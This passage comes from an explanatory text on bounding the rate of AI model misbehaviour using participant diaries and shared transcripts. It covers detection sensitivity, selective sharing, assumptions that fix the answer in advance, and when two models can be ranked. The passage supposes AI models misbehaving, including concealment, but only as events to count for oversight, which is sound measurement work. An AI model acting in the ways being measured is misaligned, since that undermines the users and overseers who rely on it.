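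The same reasoning works when participants choose which transcripts to share. Suppose they share 2,000 of their 10,000 interactions, and reviewers find misbehaviour in 60 of them, or 3%. If reviewers detect 70% to 95% of cases and raise no false alarms, the true rate in the shared interactions is between 3.2% and 4.3%. If misbehaviour is no more common in the unshared interactions, the overall rate is between 0.6% and 4.3%. That upper limit could be too low if participants held back their worst sessions.

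Some assumptions largely determine the answer in advance. Stoye criticises an earlier analysis, *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (2020), for assuming that between 60% and 90% of negative test results were correct. Under that assumption, the upper limit for infections could never fall below 40%, whatever the test results were. Diary researchers would make the same mistake if they assumed that 1% to 5% of unlogged interactions contained misbehaviour. Their upper limit would be about 5% even if participants had logged nothing. Assuming limits on sensitivity is safer because they don't fix the misbehaviour rate beforehand.

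The ranges of possible misbehaviour rates for two models will often overlap. If model A has 40 confirmed entries in 10,000 interactions and model B has 24, and sensitivity could be anywhere from 10% to 40% for each, A's rate is between 1% and 4% and B's is between 0.6% and 2.4%. Researchers can still calculate what would reverse the ranking. A has 1.67 times as many confirmed entries as B, so, sampling error aside, A is worse unless participants log its misbehaviours at least 1.67 times as readily as B's. In the earlier example of concealment, they logged A's 2.5 times as readily, and B was the worse model. Researchers who can't rule out a ratio above 1.67 shouldn't rank the two.
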